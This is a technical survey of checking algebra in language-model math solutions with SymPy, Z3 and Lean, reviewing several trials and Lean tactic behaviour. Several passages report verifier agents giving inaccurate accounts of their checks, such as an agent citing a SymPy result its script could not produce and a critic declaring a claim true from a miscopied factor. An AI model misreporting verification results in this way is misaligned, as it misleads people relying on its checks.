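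The Schwartz–Zippel bound doesn't apply to these functions because they have no degree to limit their zeros. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so if S is the set of whole numbers from 1 to a million, the false claim sin(πx) = 0 passes every time. Testing at fractions would expose the error. But |x| = x holds at every positive number, so positive test points would never show that it is false for negative ones. For such functions, agreement at many points is good evidence, but no general formula turns it into a probability.

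### Undoing the operation

Some steps, such as integration, are easier to check in reverse. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, while differentiating the answer follows fixed rules. If a writer claims that F is an indefinite integral of f, the checker differentiates F and tests whether F′ − f is zero.

Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, apply this check to integrals computed by language models. One candidate for the integral of x⁷cos(x⁴) was ¼x⁴sin(x⁴). Its derivative is x⁷cos(x⁴) + x³sin(x⁴), so the check fails with x³sin(x⁴) left over. This remainder can be used to repair the candidate, since adding ¼cos(x⁴) contributes −x³sin(x⁴) to the derivative and cancels it. In another example, the check caught a candidate that was wrong only in its sign.

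The same system also checks intermediate steps. When neither the computer algebra system nor the model could integrate an expression containing x³, the model rewrote x³ as (x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8. The integral was still hard, but checking the rewrite only required expanding polynomials.

Differentiating also avoids rejecting correct answers, which can happen when two answers are compared directly. Indefinite integrals can differ by a constant, so Shalyt and colleagues accept a numerical match if the difference is the same at all five points. For positive A and x, log x and log(Ax) are both integrals of 1/x and differ by log A. But if the program draws a new A for each point, this difference changes, and the test can reject a correct answer even though both derivatives are 1/x.

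A definite integral is a number, so the checker can't test it by differentiating but can estimate it numerically. Belyy and colleagues give an example in which the integral of x²log(1 + x) from 0 to 1 has the wrong candidate value ⅓log 2 − 5/9, which is about −0.325. The correct value is ⅔log 2 − 5/18, or about 0.184. A correct indefinite integral is not enough to justify the definite one. The derivative of −1/x is 1/x², but substituting the limits −1 and 1 into −1/x gives −2, even though 1/x² is never negative. The function 1/x² is unbounded at 0, and its integral from −1 to 1 has no finite value.

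A computer algebra system can check a formula T(n) for a sum in a similar way. It confirms the first value, then tests whether T(n) − T(n − 1) equals the nth term. For example, *SymPy* gives n·n! + n! − 1 as the total of 1·1! + 2·2! + … + n·n!. Here T(1) is 1, and the difference simplifies to n·n!, so the formula is right for every n.

Substituting a claimed root into the original equation exposes false solutions, such as x = −2 for √(x + 3) = x + 1. But it can't expose a missing one, such as x = 2 when a writer solves (2x − 7)² = (x + 1)² and finds only x = 8. To check that a list of solutions is complete, the user can solve the equation with SymPy's `solveset`. If the problem is restricted to real numbers, the user should specify that domain, because `solveset` otherwise includes complex solutions.

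### Assumptions and lost conditions

A zero test can give a result that is correct for the variables as declared but wrong for the problem. The claim √(x²) = x passes if the user has declared x positive. If the problem allows negative x, the claim is false, but the program cannot detect the mistaken declaration. Conversely, if a problem states that all lengths are positive but the parser creates ordinary complex variables, correct steps can remain undecided or fail at test points that the problem excludes.

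Assumptions therefore need to come from the problem statement and earlier lines, and both sides need to use the same ones. SymPy stores assumptions in the symbol, so an x declared positive and an x with no declared assumptions are different symbols, and subtracting one from the other does not give 0.

These claims all look like routine algebra, but each needs a condition:

| Claimed equality | Sufficient condition | What happens without it |
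|---|---|---|
| √(x²) = x | x ≥ 0 | At x = −1, the sides are 1 and −1 |
| (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = x + 1 | x ≠ 1 | At x = 1, the left side is undefined and the right side is 2 |
| √x·√y = √(xy) | x and y ≥ 0 | At x = y = −1, the sides are −1 and 1 |
| log(xy) = log x + log y | x and y > 0 | At x = y = −1, the sides are 0 and 2πi |
| log(eᶻ) = z | z is real | At z = 4i, the sides are about −2.28i and 4i |

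The two logarithm errors arise because every nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2πi, and the software has to return one of them. SymPy returns the one whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π, so the logarithm jumps by 2πi across the negative real numbers, which form a branch cut. An identity can hold on one side of a branch cut and be off by 2πi on the other. Square roots similarly change sign across a branch cut. Tests that use only positive real numbers never cross the cut. That is fine if the problem concerns only positive numbers, but such tests can miss an error that matters if the derivation later uses negative or complex ones.

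The condition x ≠ 1 is easy to miss because (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 are the same rational function. `cancel` correctly reduces their difference to 0, and random test points almost never equal 1. SymPy can also discard such a condition before the test starts, since it simplifies x/x to 1 on entry. A checker should therefore collect the denominators from the formulas as written and report "holds if x ≠ 1" instead of "holds". It can then keep the condition with the step in case a later line sets x to 1 or the step is passed to Lean, which has its own convention for division by zero.

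### An order for the tests

The tests differ in speed and in what they can establish, which suggests the following order:

1. List the permitted values and the denominators, and declare the variables to match.
2. If the step claims an integral, a sum or a root, replace the claim with the reverse operation.
3. Calculate the difference at several random permitted points. If one value is clearly not zero, the claim fails, and the point is a counterexample.
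4. If both sides are polynomials or rational functions with exact rational coefficients, use `expand` or `cancel`, which settles the matter.
5. For other formulas, try a specialized command such as `trigsimp` for trigonometric functions, and then `simplify`, with a time limit. If the result is 0, the claim holds.
6. Otherwise, record the claim as undecided, along with the number of points at which the sides agreed and the precision used.

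This short function covers the third step and a simple version of the next two:

```python
from random import randint
from sympy import Rational, cancel, simplify, sqrt, symbols

def compare(A, B, draw, tries=5):
    D = A - B
    for _ in range(tries):
        point = draw()
        value = D.subs(point).evalf(30)
        if value.is_finite and abs(value) > 1e-15:
            return "fails", point
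    if cancel(D) == 0 or simplify(D) == 0:
        return "holds", None
    return "undecided", None

x = symbols('x', real=True)
draw = lambda: {x: Rational(randint(-10**4, 10**4), 997)}

compare((x + 1)**2, x**2 + x + 1, draw)    # fails
compare((x**2 - 1)/(x - 1), x + 1, draw)   # holds, if x is not 1
compare(sqrt(x**2), x, draw)               # usually fails
```

`draw` supplies exact fractions between about −10 and 10 and must leave out any values the problem forbids. The `is_finite` test skips points where a denominator is zero. The last comparison fails as soon as `draw` produces a negative number. About one run in 32 produces no negative number in five tries, and the result is then "undecided", because the check never treats numerical agreement as proof. More tries make this outcome rarer.

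Testing points first also saves time on wrong steps, since symbolic rewriting can make a formula much longer before it gets shorter. Shalyt and colleagues caused this growth by inserting complicated expressions equal to 1 into their problems. SymPy solved all 100 original problems, which the researchers had used computer algebra to select, but only 21.9% of the versions with the inserted expressions. These were problems to solve, not equalities to check, but substituting one long formula into another creates the same clutter in a zero test.

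A time limit keeps one bad formula from blocking the rest of a derivation. The grader in *Putnam-AXIOM* stops after five seconds. The same comparison may finish on a fast computer and run out of time on a slow one, so a timeout doesn't show whether the equality holds. Splitting a long step into smaller ones may help more than a longer limit.

A result of "holds" also depends on the software working correctly. *Exploring SymPy* expresses unease about the number of reported errors in edge cases, and Shalyt and colleagues found a limit that the online system WolframAlpha evaluated incorrectly. If the symbolic result is 0 but the two sides clearly differ at a permitted point, whoever is checking should look for a software error or a mismatched assumption before blaming the writer.

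### What to do with undecided comparisons

Benchmarks that grade language models' final answers have to turn every comparison into a mark, and their rules for doing so vary. Putnam-AXIOM's grader counts timeouts as wrong. It also treats two answers as different whenever `simplify` fails to reduce their difference to 0, so a correct answer can be marked wrong because of the limits of `simplify`.

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* compared 3,990 answers to research-level problems with reference answers, using SymPy to simplify the differences. This test accepted 39.2% of the answers. Three language models then voted on whether each of the rest matched its reference. They overturned 747 of the rejections (30.8%), mostly because the answer was correct but in a different form. Under Putnam-AXIOM's rule, the study would have rejected almost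 a third of the answers it finally accepted.

The three judges all agreed in 97.2% of cases, but models can make the same mistake. The researchers also inspected 30% of these cases by hand and used the human verdict where they had one. They report that the symbolic test alone was right 81.3% of the time, but this means that it matched the final verdict, which came mostly from the judges. The study describes no numerical test between the symbolic test and the judges. Testing at a few random points would presumably have shown that many of the rejected answers were definitely wrong, leaving fewer for the judges.

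Shalyt and colleagues test each answer both ways and accept it if either test succeeds. This lets them accept correct answers that `simplify` can't handle, and they consider false acceptances highly unlikely. For polynomials, though, an answer can pass the weaker numerical test after failing the stronger symbolic one. Expansion shows that x³ + 1 and x³ differ by 1, but the numerical test accepts them as equal if all five points are large. They also leave answers out of their statistics when technical problems prevent both tests from working, which happened to 2.4% of the answers that SymPy could read. This avoids counting those answers as wrong, but it can distort the score if difficult answers are harder to test.

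A derivation checker doesn't have to give a mark, so it can record a step as undecided, but it can't omit the step because later lines may depend on it. A language model's output on an undecided step may help a reader decide where to look first, but the record should label it as model output, not as a calculated result. Agreement at random points shouldn't be recorded as a verdict either, unless the two sides are polynomials or rational functions and the Schwartz–Zippel bound applies. Undecided steps can go to Lean or to a person, together with the assumptions and test points already tried.

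## What trials of computer-algebra checking on language models found

A reliable zero test makes a language model's answers more accurate only if the checker tests the part of the solution that contains the mistake, and the model then repairs it or picks a better solution. In trials of such systems, the effect on accuracy has ranged from a gain of more than 20 percentage points to a clear loss.

### Interrupting a model as it writes

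Elimelech and colleagues tested their checker on 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered every problem five times with the checker and five times without it. The checker runs on an ordinary processor while the model keeps writing on a graphics chip. When a claim fails the numerical test, the checker deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty step, keeps the step itself, and adds a remark in the model's own voice. One such remark begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the values of the two sides as −0.193147 and 0.140186, and ends by saying that the step will be redone. The model continues from there without being told the right value. The checker intervenes at most three times per problem.

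| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

The checks added little computation. Each took 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time, and the models wrote 6 to 7% more tokens (word fragments), mostly while redoing steps. The deleted text averaged between 1.4 and 15.6 tokens per answer.

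To find out where the gains came from, Elimelech and colleagues also ran the checker on the finished answers from the uninterrupted runs to see which ones it would have flagged. Accuracy rose only among flagged answers and stayed about the same among the others. The overall gain is therefore roughly the share of answers flagged times the gain among them. For Qwen3-30B, 53% of answers were flagged and accuracy among them rose 10.2 points, which gives an overall gain of about 5.4 points, close to the measured 5.6.

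The checker found a violation in only 22 to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It can't detect errors in prose, misread problems or bad strategies. A checker that caught more errors could presumably improve scores more. The result for Qwen3-4B is weak evidence, since the reported uncertainty in its checked score, 1.0 point, is nearly as large as the gain.

A flagged answer can still be correct. Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, and the checker found a violation in at most 72% of those, or about 27% of all answers. But it flagged more than half of all answers, so about half or more of the flagged answers were correct. In some of these, the model had presumably corrected an error later. Others may have been false alarms, like the one triggered by √(x + 3) = x + 1.

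When the checker intervened, between 21 and 51% of the wrong answers with a violation came out right. This range overstates the checker's effect, because a model sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. The net gain is a better measure. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the model solved in some but not all of four other attempts. The model can solve these problems but sometimes makes a slip. The checker did little for problems the model never solved, because it supplies no new method.

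### Choosing among finished solutions

A program can also use the checks to choose between solutions without changing them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, had models write 50 solutions to each of 36 graduate and research problems from TPBench, a physics benchmark. They first removed duplicates by evaluating every final formula at five test inputs. A language-model agent then split each remaining solution into steps, wrote a SymPy script for each calculation, ran it and compared the output with the line in the solution. It then scored the whole solution 0 or 1. The agent graded each solution ten times, and the method selected the one with the highest average score.

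The researchers compared this with two simpler ways of choosing. Majority vote takes the most common answer among the 50. The plain judge is a language model that also judges each solution ten times, but without tools. The last column of the table counts the problems for which at least one of the 50 solutions was right. No method of choosing can exceed this number. Gao and colleagues give percentages, but the number of problems solved is easier to interpret because the groups are so small.

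| Model and difficulty level | Problems | Plain judge | Majority vote | SymPy agent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
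| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 86 | 27 | 42 | 48 | 60 |

The plain judge did slightly worse than picking a solution at random, which would have solved about 30 of the 86 problems on average. The SymPy agent beat majority vote in four rows, tied in two and lost in one. Its most striking result, 54.5% against 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on research problems, is a difference of two problems. The evidence against the plain judge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the SymPy agent beats a vote, which needs no checker. On 20 hard problems from AIME, an American school competition, the agent and the vote both solved 16 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent solved five and the vote three.

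It is also unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from SymPy, because the agent reads solutions step by step, which the plain judge doesn't have to do. Gao and colleagues credit both the rereading and the scripts. The agent split a solution into 8.2 steps on average and wrote a script for 83% of them. If all 50 solutions to a problem were different, grading each one ten times would take about 3,400 scripts. In 31% of problems, several solutions still tied for the top score, and a model had to compare them in pairs. In the trial of the plain judge, this tie-break was hardly better than chance.

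Scripts work well for algebra, derivatives and ordinary integrals. One solution about the distribution of galaxies needed the integral of x times a normal density with standard deviation σ, from a lower limit ν upwards. The solution gave σ²e^(−ν²/2σ²)/√(2π), but SymPy's result had σ in place of σ². The two formulas agree at σ = 1, so a check using only that simple value would have missed the error. The agent also noted that some later lines followed correctly from the wrong integral, which helps a reader find the original mistake.

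SymPy has no general tools for the tensor calculations of general relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory. The agent sometimes marked down correct steps in these calculations because it couldn't verify them. It had to give every solution a 0 or a 1, so it couldn't record a step as undecided.

### A critic that calls SymPy and Z3

Zhou and Zhang's system, MATH-VF, evaluates a single solution. One language model translates the solution, then another, the critic, examines each conclusion together with its premises. The critic can use SymPy or the solver Z3. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, served as both translator and critic.

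Zhou and Zhang compared MATH-VF with a **process reward model**, a model trained to score each step of a solution without proving anything. They used ProcessBench, which requires a checker to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The scores combine accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of the problems | MATH-VF | Process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B) |
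|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 77.2 | 87.3 |
| MATH (competitions) | 73.4 | 80.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 69.5 | 71.1 |
| Average | 74.1 | 78.3 |

The trained model did better on average, but its score fell by 16 points from the easiest set to the hardest, while MATH-VF's fell by about 8. Zhou and Zhang attribute MATH-VF's smaller drop to splitting solutions into small steps, because a small step isn't necessarily hard to judge even when the problem is hard. This is plausible, though much of the difference between the two drops comes from the trained model's lead on easy problems. MATH-VF was ahead on only one of the two harder sets. Its practical advantage is that it needs no training, so it can use a model whose weights aren't released.

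In a second test, MATH-VF judged whether solutions to 500 problems from the MATH dataset contained errors. It was right about 92 to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the solutions, while the same critic without tools was right about 88 to 91% of the time. Accuracy was high partly because most of the solutions were correct. For example, 89.5% of DeepSeek-V3's solutions were correct, so a checker that accepted all of them would score about 89.5%. On these solutions, the critic scored 89.5% without tools and 95.7% with formalization and tools.

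The benefit shrank when Zhou and Zhang used the verdicts to improve answers. Sending the critic's objections back to the model that wrote the solution raised accuracy by 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points over a single attempt. When the critic chose among eight solutions, accuracy was 5 points higher than with majority vote for the smallest model, less than 1 point higher for two others, and 0.7 points lower for the fourth.

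### How a tool's result becomes a verdict

In all of MATH-VF's checks, a language model stands between the tool and the verdict. Zhou and Zhang's worked example, in which a wrong sign in a factorization led to the verdict "True", shows the danger. The critic has to decide whether x² < y whenever f is negative, where f is the expanded form of (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y − 1). The log of its work shows where the wrong sign came in:

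1. Before calling any tool, the critic writes the second factor as x² − y + 1.
2. The critic asks the symbolic calculator to factor f, and the log shows the same wrong product as the calculator's result.
3. The critic observes that 3ˣ + 1 is always positive, so f is negative exactly when the second factor is.
4. It asks Z3 whether x² − y + 1 < 0 and x² ≥ y can both hold. Z3 finds that they can't, which is true.
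5. The critic declares the claim true.

With the correct factor, Z3 would have refuted the claim, which fails whenever x² is at least y but less than y + 1.

SymPy is very unlikely to have made this mistake, because factoring such an expression is routine. MATH-VF's critic sends its request to another language model, which runs SymPy and reports back. That model may have repeated the critic's guess, or someone may have mistyped the example while preparing the paper. The log doesn't include the code or SymPy's raw output, so readers can't tell where the error came from.

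A similar fault appears in one of Gao and colleagues' examples, about the creation of particles in an expanding universe. The solution claimed that the imaginary part of a certain integral was −√(k² − m²a²)/H. The agent rejected this and reported that SymPy had found an extra a in the denominator. But the agent's script starts from

(ma/H)·(log-free constant √2 − log X − i√(X² − 1)), with X = k/(ma),

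and only the last term is imaginary. It equals −(ma/H)√(X² − 1), which simplifies to exactly what the solution said. With k = 10, m = 1, a = 2 and H = 1, both are about −9.80, while the output that the agent reported would be −4.90. That output can't have come from the script.

The solution's formula was nevertheless wrong. Integrating directly gives an imaginary part of size πm/(2H), or about 1.57 for the same values. The agent was right to reject the solution, but its reason and its correction were both wrong. Gao and colleagues call this verification less convincing than their others and note that the script never calculated the integral. For another step, the agent wrote its conclusion as a comment in the script instead of computing it.

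The galaxy example contains the opposite fault. Its last line, as printed, has the term 1 + erfc(z), but the preceding line leads to 1 + erf(z), where erf is the error function, erfc is 1 − erf, and z is 1/(bσ√2). At b = σ = 1, the two terms are about 1.32 and 1.68. The agent used erf in its script, which corrected the error it was supposed to find, and it passed the printed line as correct.

How the verdict is drawn from the tool's output therefore needs checking as much as the algebra does. A program can store every script with its raw output so that someone can rerun it. It can also use code to compare the output with the written line of algebra, instead of asking a model to read both.

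The program also needs a rule for when the tool returns no result. *HELIOS* (2026) describes an agent that plans spacecraft trajectories and uses SymPy to check differential equations derived by a language model. If SymPy finds an error, the language model gets up to three rounds to fix it. If simplification times out, the agent skips the check and writes code from the unchecked equations. Timeouts are likely with complicated physical models, such as that of a solar sail, so the hardest derivations can go unchecked.

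### Trials on 2026 models

Most of the models in these trials are small or dated. Elimelech and colleagues used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and the models in the other two trials date from 2025 or earlier. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 170 competition problems. Its system, AGPV, turns a solution into an ordered list of claims and checks them one at a time, using SymPy, Z3 or other Python code when a calculation is needed. It stops at the first failure, because later lines may depend on the error. One agent then summarizes the evidence, and another rewrites the solution from the failed claim onward. The cycle can repeat up to three times.

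The list also includes claims that the problem requires but the solution leaves unstated, such as the claim that there are no other roots. If a writer solves x² = 4 and gives only x = 2, AGPV compares the answer with the full set of solutions, −2 and 2, and that claim fails.

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | AGPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.8% | 51.2% | 66.5% |
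| Qwen3.6 35B | 53.5% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.5% | 30.6% | 52.4% |
| Average | 42.2% | 50.3% | 63.8% |

In Self-Refine, the strongest alternative on average, a model criticizes and revises its own work without tools. Another alternative, ProgCo-Py, runs Python but starts its checks from the final answer, and it averaged 49.4%. AGPV corrected 152 of the 680 answers and changed only 5 from right to wrong. This gain is much larger than the one Elimelech and colleagues measured, and it took much more computation. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, AGPV used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 36,000 for Self-Refine.

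Zou and colleagues tested the models with extended reasoning turned off, so the models didn't work through problems at length before answering. This presumably lowered the first scores and left more errors to repair. They also changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the algebra tools contributed. Models still choose the claims, write the code and judge simple steps unaided. If AGPV reaches its limit after a correction, it returns the corrected solution without checking it again.

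*AMTFV* (2026) describes a related design in which the checking model initiates calculations. It writes a request between two markers, and the closing marker pauses its text until a mathematical toolbox returns the result. Along with the formula, the request can include the variables and side conditions, such as permitted values and known constraints. Elimelech and colleagues' checker doesn't receive this context, but it doesn't rely on a model to identify which lines need checking.

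Checking can also make a good model perform worse. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) built a system in which DeepSeek's chat model split each problem into parts, SymPy checked the parts, and the system combined them into an answer. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model alone solved all 20 every time. The SymPy verifier had passed all 42 of its own test cases. The errors came from wrong subproblems that the model had set and from final answers that changed after the checks. Splitting up a problem to check it can therefore introduce errors. Yin acknowledges that this small test can't show that checking never helps, because the model's perfect baseline left nothing to improve.

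None of these trials tests step checking on a leading 2026 model with extended reasoning turned on. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tests 39 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but uses SymPy only to compare their final answers with reference answers. When that comparison fails or is inconclusive, another language model grades the answer.

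## Stating a step in Lean and proving it

A zero test compares two expressions, but squaring both sides of √(x + 3) = x + 1 involves claiming that one equation follows from another. Lean can check such a claim once someone writes it as a theorem.

### From a step to a theorem

A Lean theorem lists the variables with their types, then the premises (called hypotheses in Lean), then the goal, which is the new line of algebra. A type specifies what kind of object a variable is, such as a real number (ℝ) or a natural number (ℕ). The example below shows the squaring step, with its proof after `:= by`. The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and proved theorems.

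```lean
import Mathlib

theorem squaring_step (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x + 3)
    (h : Real.sqrt (x + 3) = x + 1) :
    x + 3 = x ^ 2 + 2 * x + 1 := by
  have hs : Real.sqrt (x + 3) ^ 2 = x + 3 := Real.sq_sqrt hx
  rw [h] at hs
  linarith
```

The premise `h` is line 1 of the derivation. The premise `hx` is the side condition that x + 3 is not negative, which the written solution leaves out because √(x + 3) has no real value otherwise. The proof works as follows:

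1. `have` records that the square of √(x + 3) is x + 3. This comes from the Mathlib theorem `Real.sq_sqrt`, which needs `hx`.
2. `rw` uses line 1 to replace √(x + 3) with x + 1, which gives (x + 1)² = x + 3.
3. `linarith` expands the square and rearranges the result into the goal.

Commands such as `rw` and `linarith`, which build part of a proof automatically, are called tactics.

Lean can also disprove the claim that line 1 is equivalent (`↔`) to line 5, "x = 1 or x = −2". In the code, `¬` means "not" and `∀ x` means "for every x".

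```lean
theorem not_equivalent :
    ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, (Real.sqrt (x + 3) = x + 1 ↔ x = 1 ∨ x = -2) := by
  intro h
  have h2 := (h (-2)).mpr (Or.inr rfl)
  have h3 := Real.sqrt_nonneg ((-2 : ℝ) + 3)
  linarith
```

The proof assumes the equivalence and applies it to x = −2, which would make √1 equal to −1. `linarith` then derives a contradiction from that equation and the theorem that square roots are never negative.

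### What the algebra tactics prove

| Tactic | What it does | Example | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ring` | Proves identities that follow from the rules of addition, subtraction and multiplication | (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 | Ignores premises, and can't prove a/a = 1 |
| `field_simp` | Clears denominators that it can prove are not zero | Turns x + 1/x = 2 into x² + 1 = 2x, if x ≠ 0 | Often leaves a polynomial equation for `ring` |
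| `norm_num` | Calculates with explicit numbers | (−2)² + (−2) − 2 = 0 | Most claims that depend on a variable |
| `linarith` | Combines linear equations and inequalities | a > c, from a > b and b > c | 0 ≤ x² |
| `nlinarith` | Multiplies inequalities together and adds facts about squares, then works like `linarith` | xy ≥ 6, from x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3 | May need a hint or run out of time |
| `positivity` | Shows from an expression's form that it is positive, nonnegative or nonzero | x² + 1 > 0 | x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0, because of the subtraction |
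| `grind` | Combines several solvers, including one for polynomial equations | xy = 1, from x²y = 1 and xy² = y | 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1 |

`ring` resembles the normal-form test for polynomials, but it also produces a proof. It treats anything it can't break down further, such as sin(x + y), as a single unknown. In an example from Mathlib's documentation, `ring` can't prove sin(x + y) + sin(y + x) = 2 sin(x + y) because the sums inside the sines are in different orders. A related tactic, `ring_nf`, succeeds because it also rearranges the inner sums.

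Before `field_simp` cancels a denominator, it looks for a proof that the denominator isn't zero, either among the premises or by using tactics such as `positivity` and `norm_num`. According to Mathlib's documentation, it skips the cancellation if it finds no proof, so a denominator left in the result often means a side condition is missing. Developers rewrote `field_simp` in 2025, and some older proofs no longer work. Zhang (2025) found, in *field_simp doesn't work as well in version 4.23 as it did*, that the tactic alone no longer proved 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and that the proof now needed `ring` as well.

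A newer tactic, `field`, roughly combines the two. It proves x/(x + y) + y/(x + y) = 1 from the premise x + y ≠ 0. But it can fail on a correct step just because the terms of a sum are in a different order. Mathlib's documentation gives the example a/(a + b) + b/(b + a) = 1, with the premise b + a ≠ 0, which `field` can't prove until `ring_nf` has put the sums in the same order.

To prove an inequality, `linarith` assumes the opposite and looks for a combination of inequalities that is impossible. In the example a > c, it assumes a ≤ c. Adding this to b < a and c < b gives a + b + c < a + b + c, which is false. The tactic can't prove 0 ≤ x² because it treats x² as an unknown unrelated to x.

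`grind` arrived in 2025 and can do the work of several older tactics. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)*, it can prove a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 9 from a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7. It also has a solver for linear inequalities but is weak on nonlinear ones. In *Is there a substitute for polyrith yet?*, Irving (2025) reported that `grind` failed to prove 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1 for real x. Another user replied that `grind` doesn't support nonlinear reasoning about real numbers. `nlinarith` proves this inequality when given the hint that (x − 1)² is never negative.

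### Why a faulty tactic does not prove a false statement

The kernel checks every finished proof, so a bug in a tactic normally leads to an error message rather than a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) describes such a bug in `grind`, which could treat two forms of the same fixed-length binary number as different values and in one case built a proof that the kernel rejected.

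The kernel can have bugs too. The same release fixed five soundness bugs, which could let Lean accept a proof of a false statement, and a possible sixth. Some of them required malicious code running inside Lean. Two could also affect users of `comparator`, a tool for checking submitted proofs, unless they also ran an independent checker such as `nanoda`. The next release fixed three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, 2026). Most of the August bugs involved technical features of Lean's type system, so an ordinary proof about polynomials is very unlikely to depend on one. They matter more when a person or program is looking for any way to get a proof accepted. Lean can export proofs, so other programs can check them independently, as de Moura (2025) points out in *The grind Tactic*.

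The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements that Lean takes as true without proof. The command `#print axioms squaring_step` lists the axioms that the squaring theorem depends on. Most Mathlib proofs use only the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If a proof contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the list includes `sorryAx`.

Users can add their own axioms to Lean. Lewis and Wu (2021), in *A bi-directional extensible interface between Lean and Mathematica*, describe a tactic that uses Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra system, to simplify an expression and then adds the resulting equation to Lean as an axiom. They use it for an identity between Bessel functions that would be hard to prove formally. The kernel accepts whatever follows from such an axiom, so an error in Mathematica's output could lead Lean to accept a false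 theorem.

A person also needs to check the definitions and the statement. If someone types x − 3 instead of x + 3, the kernel checks the proof just as strictly, but the result is about a different equation.

### Values for undefined operations

Division of real numbers in Lean has to return a number even when the divisor is zero, so Mathlib assigns values to operations that mathematicians usually leave undefined. Subtraction and division of natural numbers cause similar surprises because they have to return natural numbers.

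| Expression | Value in Lean | A familiar rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| x/0 for real x | 0 | x · (1/x) = 1 fails at x = 0 |
| 2 − 3 in the natural numbers | 0 | (a − b) + b = a fails, since (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 |
| 1/2 in the natural numbers or integers | 0 | (a/b) · b = a fails, since (1/2) · 2 is 0 |
| √(−4) in the real numbers | 0 | (√x)² = x fails at x = −4 |

Setting 1/0 to 0 does not make Lean inconsistent, because the usual rules of arithmetic require a · (1/a) = 1 only when a is not zero and do not specify a value for 1/0. The essay *divide by zero* notes that many theorem provers use this convention.

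Whole-number division can cause errors even in formulas about real numbers. If x is real and someone types `x ^ (1/2)` to mean the square root, Lean by default treats `1/2` as division of natural numbers. The exponent is then 0, so the expression equals 1.

Physics Derivation Graph's *a single step fully verified using SymPy and Lean* (2025) shows how division by zero can make a routine step false. The project breaks physics derivations into steps with named rules, and the example multiplies both sides of T = 1/f by f to get fT = 1. T is the period of an oscillation and f is its frequency. A short SymPy function multiplies each old side by f, subtracts the corresponding new side, and returns "valid" because both differences simplify to zero. But the check has no record that f must not be zero. In Lean, f = 0 gives T = 1/0 = 0, so fT is 0 and the conclusion is false. The theorem therefore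 needs f ≠ 0 as a premise:

```lean
example (T f : ℝ) (hf : f ≠ 0) (h : T = 1 / f) : f * T = 1 := by
  rw [h]
  field
```

Physics Derivation Graph discusses declaring T and f as positive reals, but uses the extra premise f ≠ 0 because Mathlib has far fewer theorems about positive reals than about reals. Its Lean theorem states that T = 1/f and fT = 1 are equivalent. Only the direction from T = 1/f to fT = 1 needs the premise, because fT = 1 already rules out f = 0.

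Square roots can cause the same kind of false alarm. The equation √(x − 3) = x has no real solution, and squaring it to get x − 3 = x² is a valid step. In Lean, however, x = 0 satisfies the first equation, because √(−3) is 0, but not the second, which becomes −3 = 0. The step is therefore false in Lean unless the theorem includes the premise x − 3 ≥ 0. The squaring step in the running example is true even without `hx`. If x + 3 were negative, Lean's square root would be 0, so line 1 would give x = −1, but then x + 3 would be 2, which is not negative.

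Worse, Lean can prove a line that is wrong on paper. Suppose a writer claims that (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0 has the solutions 1 and −1. On paper, 1 is not a solution, because it makes the denominator zero. But Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so both numbers satisfy the equation and Lean can prove the claim.

To expose the error, the left side of the equivalence has to include the condition x ≠ 1, as in "x ≠ 1 and (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0". The claim then fails at x = 1. Adding x ≠ 1 as a premise of the theorem doesn't expose the error, because the theorem then makes no claim about x = 1.

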